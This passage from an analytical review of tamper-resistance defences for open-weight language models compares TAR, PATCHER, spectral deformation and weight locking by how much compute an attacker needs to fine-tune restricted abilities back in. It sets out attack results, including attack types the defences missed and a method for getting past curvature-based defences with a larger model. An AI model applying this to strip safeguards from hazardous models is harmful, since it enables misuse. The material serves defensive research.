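After that time, an attack on the protected model costs as much as an attack on the reference model costs today. Both attacks have become cheaper by the same factor, so the ratio of their costs hasn't changed. Falling prices therefore matter most to a defender who wants to keep the cost above a fixed sum. To keep the cost of an attack above $10,000 for five years at this rate, the defender has to start with a safeguard that costs about $73,000 to overcome.

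The trend is uneven. Epoch AI found an improvement of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then a doubling roughly every year as buyers moved to newer chips. A tenfold multiplier would last about 40 years at the slow pace and a little over three years at the fast one.

Chip rents, however, have risen recently. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that the rent for an H100 had risen 35% since January 2026 and the rent for the newer B200 had risen 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At Epoch AI's average rate, the first increase cancels about nine months of progress and the second about two years. In October the cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 an hour to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Most attackers would rent, so for now their costs are rising.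 A defender would be rash to rely on this, because published weights stay available for much longer than a chip shortage is likely to last.

Better training methods reduce the compute needed, even without better chips. The shortest time to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from Jordan's 3.29 seconds to Fable's 1.83 on the same type of A100, a factor of 1.8. The change is much larger over a longer period. The best published result in 2011 was 80.5%, from a run that used 26 times as many operations as Jordan's. These improvements reduce the compute needed to train a replacement model as well as to carry out an attack, so they lower the maximum compute that any safeguard can add.

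### Who could pay

Whether a given cost is high enough depends on whom the developer wants to stop. Suppose a hobbyist will spend $100, a loose online community that wants popular models unlocked can raise $1 million, and a state or a large terrorist group will spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The table applies these budgets to the two language models discussed above and an imaginary one that cost $100 million in compute.

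| Attacker | DETER's largest model ($240 to replace) | *Deep Ignorance* ($43,000 to replace) | Imaginary large model ($100 million to replace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, $100 | 41% of the replacement cost | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Online community, $1 million | Over 4,000 replacements | 23 replacements | 1% |
| State or large armed group, 1% to 10% | $2 to $24 | $430 to $4,300 | $1 million to $10 million |

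For the two existing models, the budgets in the bottom row are very low. No state would stop at $24, and anyone with $1 million can train a replacement. Safeguards on models this small can affect only people with little money and perhaps people in a hurry.

Nobody has tested whether an attack on the large model would take the same 0.01% share of the pre-training cost as the attack on DETER. If it did, it would cost $10,000, which is too much for the hobbyist but easily affordable for the community. To keep the community out, the safeguard would have to hold until the attacker had spent 1% of the pre-training cost, 100 times DETER's share. To keep out the best-funded attackers, who might spend 10%, it would have to hold up to 1,000 times DETER's share.

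Even a safeguard that met that standard would not stop attackers who can pay for the full training run. But it could make them easier to detect, because a chip supplier or a government has some chance of noticing a $100 million training run and almost none of noticing 32 seconds on a rented H100. The online community is a harder problem than its budget suggests, because once it publishes an unlocked model, hobbyists only need to download it.

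## Whether a defender can make the cost grow faster than attackers can pay

A safeguard would have to be hundreds of times stronger than DETER to keep out well-funded attackers, and developers can use DETER only during pre-training. For finished models, researchers have tried training against longer simulated attacks, so that a real attacker needs more steps, and altering the weights or the architecture, so that each step achieves less or takes more compute. How well either approach can work depends on how much more an attacker has to spend when the defender spends twice as much.

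### Training against longer attacks

TAR, the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, is an early attempt to make attacks on large language models take more steps. Like Sophon, it trains the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 steps. They also sampled the attacked copy every few steps and treated each sample as the result of a shorter attack.

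Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens after a simulated attack. This kept the attacker's loss high for all 64 steps. They chose this objective because maximizing the attacker's loss directly had taught the model to produce a huge loss in the opening steps and a low one later.

In a real 1,000-step attack, the model whose biology capability was blocked stayed almost as uncertain as possible for about the first 200 steps. Its loss then levelled off above 7 and stayed there until the end, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability below one in a thousand. The same attack undid an older unlearning method in under 20 steps.

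The defence held up less reliably in other runs of that length. After Qi and colleagues' re-test, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that their data-loading program had ignored the seeds they set, so their original test attacks used orders of examples that the defence had already trained against. With new orders, five repeats of a 1,000-step attack all stayed on the plateau for 500 steps, but the results varied after that. Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning in an early version of their paper, but they reduced this to hundreds in the version for the 2025 ICLR conference.

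To test whether more defensive effort helps, Tamirisa and colleagues built versions with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. With longer simulations, the attacker's loss plateaued at a higher level and stayed there longer. They describe this as exchanging compute for robustness, but they plotted only the attacker's loss, not how much fine-tuning it took to recover the biology knowledge.

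The relearning tests of Rosati and colleagues give a rough price. At the fastest learning rate for each, the TAR model took about 66 steps to reach 60% on the biology test and the undefended model took 10, so TAR added 56 steps. If they followed the original recipe, building the defence had taken at least 48,000 simulated steps, or more than 800 for each step it added. (Steps can differ in batch size, so the ratio is only approximate.)

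A defender also has to simulate different types of attack, as well as longer ones. One type that TAR's simulations had left out raised the biology score to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues included it, the score after that attack fell to 29.7%, and the average over all their test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The defender can fix such a weakness, but has to find it before release and run more simulations. The finished biology safeguard also lowered the model's score on a test of other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

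### Reusing a simulated attack

TAR discards its simulated attacks after one update of the real weights, so doubling their length roughly doubles the training compute they require. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, introduces PATCHER, a method that gets more use out of each simulated attack.

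PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps, then subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference, $\delta$, records how far the attack moved every weight. For the next 1,000 updates, the program adds this same $\delta$ to the current weights instead of simulating a new attack, and minimizes

$$L_{def}(\theta)=\alpha\,L_{+}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{+}(\theta)$$

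where $L_{+}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and after the attack has displaced it. The program then simulates a fresh attack, and the cycle runs 15 times. That makes 4,500 simulated steps for 15,000 updates. Simulating a new attack for every update would have taken 4.5 million.

The argument for long simulations is a bound on the defender's error. Ideally, each update would follow the gradient that best preserves safe answers after a real attack of $T_{test}$ steps. The defender only has a gradient from a simulation of $T_{train}$ steps. Let $\sigma$ be the distance between the two gradients, divided by the length of the ideal one. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and a simulation no longer than the real attack, Proposition 1 states that

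$$\sigma \ \le\ \eta\,\big(M_{-}T_{test}+M_{+}G\,(T_{test}-T_{train})\big)+O(\eta^{2})$$

Here $M_{-}$ and $M_{+}$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change as the weights move. $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one during the steps that the simulation leaves out. The term with $T_{test}-T_{train}$ accounts for stopping the simulation early, and it is zero when the simulation is as long as the attack.

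The term $M_{-}T_{test}$ remains, however long the simulation. It comes from ignoring how the released weights affect the attack's path, as Sophon and TAR also do. For a simulation of exactly the right length, the bound without the approximation is

$$\sigma \ \le\ (1-\eta M_{-})^{-T_{test}}-1$$

which grows exponentially with the length of the attack. The guarantee that an update helps requires $\sigma$ to be below 1, and this bound passes 1 after about $0.69/(\eta M_{-})$ steps. With the learning rate of $10^{-5}$ used in the experiments and an invented value of 100 for $M_{-}$, that is about 690 steps. The defence may work for longer, because the real error can be much smaller than the bound. But the proposition also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's data and learning rate, which is generous.

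In the main experiment, the attacker fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps, on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. After this attack, the model defended with PATCHER gave harmful replies to 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points over five seeds. The model with only ordinary safety training did so for 56.0%. Three other defences, Vaccine, Booster and TAR, did no better than ordinary safety training in this test.

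Changing the conditions usually narrowed the gap. The figures are percentages of AdvBench requests that received harmful replies.

| Condition | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 56.0 | 18.2 |
| Main experiment, scored by four other AI judges | 19.5 to 31.1 | 14.0 to 21.9 |
| Twice the learning rate | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| Harmful examples from a different collection, Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 |
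| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 56.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 90.7 | 56.4 |

Changing the AI model that judges which replies are harmful matters most. With the judge used in the main experiment, the gap between PATCHER and the ordinary model was 38 points. With each of the four other judges, it was between 5 and 10 points, mainly because they classified far fewer of the ordinary model's replies as harmful. PATCHER did better every time, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

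The larger PATCHER models gave more harmful replies, unlike the DETER models, which became more resistant with size. The ordinary Llama was also much easier to corrupt than either Qwen model, so model family may explain part of this. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The researchers suspect that larger datasets push the weights in more varied directions, which the stored $\delta$ doesn't cover.

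The most informative experiment on the exchange rate varied the length of the simulated attack. PATCHER offered little protection at 50 steps and improved rapidly up to 300, after which longer simulations brought diminishing returns. If the difference between simulated and real length were the main source of error, the gains should have continued towards 2,000 steps, the length of the real attack. The researchers think the simulated and real attacks move in different directions because they use different training data, so a longer simulation can make the mismatch worse. Simulating the attack more often did help, and computing a new $\delta$ every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 reduced harmful replies from 18.2% to 8.8%.

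An appendix to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also varies the length of the real attack. On average across those lengths, the PATCHER model gave 51% fewer harmful replies on AdvBench than a model with ordinary safety training, and the researchers report a consistent gap as the attacks got longer. This is encouraging, but it compares the models after attacks of the same length. It doesn't show how many more steps an attacker would need to make the PATCHER model as harmful as the ordinary one.

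PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, while the same number of ordinary updates took one hour. At the speed of ordinary updates, the 2,000-step attack would take about eight minutes. The defender could easily use more compute, but simply lengthening the simulations doesn't look like a good way to use it.

### How curvature sets the number of steps

A defence trained on simulated attacks may fail against an attack that nobody simulated. Rosati and colleagues instead looked for a limit on how fast *any* ordinary training method can make progress.

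Suppose that the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12 h a^2$, where $a$ is the distance from the lowest point and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $ha$, so one training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$a \leftarrow a-\eta h a=(1-\eta h)\,a$$

If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, the factor in brackets is below $-1$. Each step then overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than before, so training diverges. The learning rate must therefore stay below $2/h$.

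Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every direction in a model's parameter space. The sharpest curvature limits that rate, which slows progress in the gentler directions. The number of steps therefore grows with the condition number, the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest, as in the analysis of BECON. If the defender makes the sharpest direction 100 times sharper and leaves the gentlest unchanged, the attack takes about 100 times as many steps.

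The attacker also can't lower the learning rate indefinitely, because below some rate the updates are too small to have any effect. Rosati and colleagues put this minimum at around $10^{-6}$ for many language models. With enough curvature, the defender can leave the attacker no usable rate, because any rate high enough to have an effect makes training diverge.

They also considered moving the released weights further from the solutions an attacker wants, because the number of steps also depends on that distance. But pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push them away had not worked.

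### Spectral deformation

Rosati and colleagues proposed spectral deformation, a way to raise curvature, at a workshop in 2025, and their 2026 paper develops the theory behind it. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. They prove that large singular values can guarantee a minimum curvature in the loss. Their method scales up the largest singular values in selected layers and compensates elsewhere so that the model's answers stay the same. Applying it to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds.

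On a version of Llama 3.1 that had unlearned hazardous biology, a multiplier of 10,000 made every attack diverge at all five learning rates and all three seeds tested, usually within about ten steps. Attacks that trained the model to comply with harmful requests were harder to stop, and failed every time only once the multiplier reached one million. Even a multiplier of one billion changed scores on general tests by no more than about a point.

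A small multiplier can make the model easier to attack. In the 20-billion-weight model, an attack at the lowest learning rate took 580 steps to reach its target with no defence and about 16 with a multiplier of 1,000, although at least one of those runs damaged the model. A sharper loss produces larger gradients, which speed up the attack as long as it remains stable. With a multiplier of 10,000, all the attacks diverged.

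Spectral deformation also obstructs a hospital fine-tuning the model on patient notes as much as someone training it on hazardous biology, so a developer who wants others to adapt the model would lose much of the benefit of publishing it.

All these results are for attackers who use ordinary training methods. For an attacker who knows about the defence, Rosati and colleagues prove a much less favourable result. If the defender has raised the largest singular value to $M$, the attacker can reduce it to

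$$M^{1/k}$$

by training a model at most about $k$ times as large. A value of one million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size. If training works normally below some value $m$, the attacker needs

$$k=\frac{\ln M}{\ln m}$$

so the defender has to *square* $M$ to double the size of the attacker's model.

The theorem also covers methods other than spectral deformation. Under standard assumptions about neural networks, any method that can raise curvature without limit while preserving the model's answers must do so through the model's weight matrices, so the same attack applies. This rules out a permanent barrier built on curvature alone, but not defences that work in other ways, such as leaving the knowledge out of the model.

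The researchers deformed all the layers of a language model with 360 million weights and measured the burden on the attacker. The attacker needed a model about 4 times as large as the defended one at a multiplier of 100,000, about 6 times as large at one million, and about 10 times as large at ten million. The size grew faster than the formula predicts because moderately large values in many layers compound. Still, at the highest multiplier a training step took only 7.5 seconds, compared with 2.7 before the enlargement, so 100 steps would take less than 13 minutes.

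Raising the multiplier takes the defender almost no effort, but computers can store only numbers up to a certain size. Without that limit, the defender could keep raising it until an attack needed a lot of compute, even if the compute needed grew slowly. The defence also makes the model larger. The 360-million-weight model had grown to 876 million weights before the attacker did anything.

### Making each step more expensive

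The total compute an attacker needs also depends on how much each training step uses. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) increased the compute per step by exploiting a difference between running a model and training it. When a model is only answering questions, the computer can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. During training, the computer works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, so it has to keep those outputs in memory or calculate them again.

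Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple replaced one large block in every layer of the model with a chain of about 140 thin ones. They trained each chain to imitate the block it replaced, then trained all the chains together to reproduce the original model's predictions. The new model has about as many weights as the original and does about as much arithmetic when answering, but it produces many more intermediate results during training.

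They measure success by a locking factor $\kappa$. If $f$ is the original model, $g$ the locked one and $p$ a target level, locking requires

$$C(g\to p)\ \ge\ \kappa\, C(f\to p)$$

where $C$ is the attacker's cost in chip-hours. This is a cost multiplier with the original model as the reference. By their definition, the attacker's cost includes any search for good settings, which most tests leave out.

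The main test used a locked Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles at four learning rates. The locked model took 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the original took to reach the same loss. It also used a third more compute per token because it had to recalculate intermediate results, so it needed at least 6.4 times as much compute overall. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the multiple was at least 13.3. Neither locked model reached its original's best loss before the test ended.

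In actual running time, the ratios were 109 and 189. Sakamoto and colleagues treat these as upper limits, since a better program could run the locked model faster. The lower figures are more useful for judging the defence, but they depend on a target that the locked model could barely reach. The ratio might be smaller for an attacker who would accept a smaller improvement.

Locking was less effective when the attacker had little data. With one million tokens to train on repeatedly, the smaller locked model needed only three times as many tokens as the original to reach its best loss. With five million, it needed 8.3 times as many. An attacker in a dangerous field with few documents might be closer to the one-million-token case.

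The larger locked models also lost more general knowledge. On a broad academic exam, locking reduced accuracy from 40.3% to 36.8% in the smallest model, from 55.4% to 48.5% in the middle one, and from 73.0% to 58.1% in the largest, which has eight billion weights. Sakamoto and colleagues gave all three the same amount of imitation training, and they expect the largest to improve with more. That seems plausible, because tripling the final phase for the smallest model restored its ability to predict Wikipedia text. But it would mean that the defender has to use more compute to lock larger models.

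Locking doesn't remove knowledge, so to protect a model, a developer would first have to make it weak in the restricted domain and then lock it. Like spectral deformation, locking makes harmless fine-tuning take more compute.

### One-time costs on both sides

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that a defender can justify using a lot of compute to lock a model, because the locking happens once and the compute is spread over every use of the model. They acknowledge that an attacker's compute can be spread in the same way if one attacker unlocks the model and shares the unlocked version.

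They found that recovery takes about as much compute as locking did. Locking the smallest model took $6.2\times10^{18}$ operations, which is about four hours and $12 on one H100 at the speed and rental price used for DETER. So each dollar the defender spends costs the attacker roughly a dollar, though it may be somewhat more because efficient recovery needs text similar to the developer's training data. This is a far better rate for the defender than TAR seems to offer. A company could outspend a hobbyist at that rate, but it would need to spend $1 million to impose a $1 million cost on an online community.

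The lock would also slow the model for ordinary users. Even with specially written software, the locked eight-billion-weight model took 1.22 times as long as the original to process prompts of 32,768 tokens and 2.35 times as long for prompts of 1,024. Users would face this slowdown every time they ran the model, whereas an attacker needs the extra computation only once for each new model. A defender can reduce the slowdown by using shorter chains, but this also weakens the lock.

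To compare such trade-offs, let $D$ be what the defender spends and $A$ the cost of the cheapest attack that works. Over some range, the relationship might follow a power law:

$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

If $s$ is 1, doubling the defender's spending doubles the attacker's cost. The attacker's cost grows faster than the defender's only if $s$ is greater than 1. To offset five years of falling chip prices, an attack has to start out about 7.3 times as expensive. That would take 7.3 times the defensive spending if $s$ is 1, 54 times if $s$ is one half, and 2.7 times if $s$ is 2.

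No published experiment on these methods measures $s$. TAR's experiments with four simulation lengths produced loss curves, not measurements of the compute an attack needs. PATCHER's experiment measured how harmful the model was after an attack of fixed length. Glarou and Jaggi measured the compute needed to attack DETER, but they varied the size of the model, and the defence added about 2% to pre-training compute each time.

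A decisive experiment would use one method to build protected models with defence budgets that span a factor of at least 100, with several copies at each budget. Researchers who know how the defence works would then attack every copy with many recipes until the restricted skill returned. The slope of attack cost against defence cost on a log-log plot is $s$. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, ideally including models too expensive for most attackers to replace. If $s$ stayed above 1 as the models grew, defenders could keep raising the attacker's cost by a larger factor than their own, until an attack cost as much as training a replacement model.
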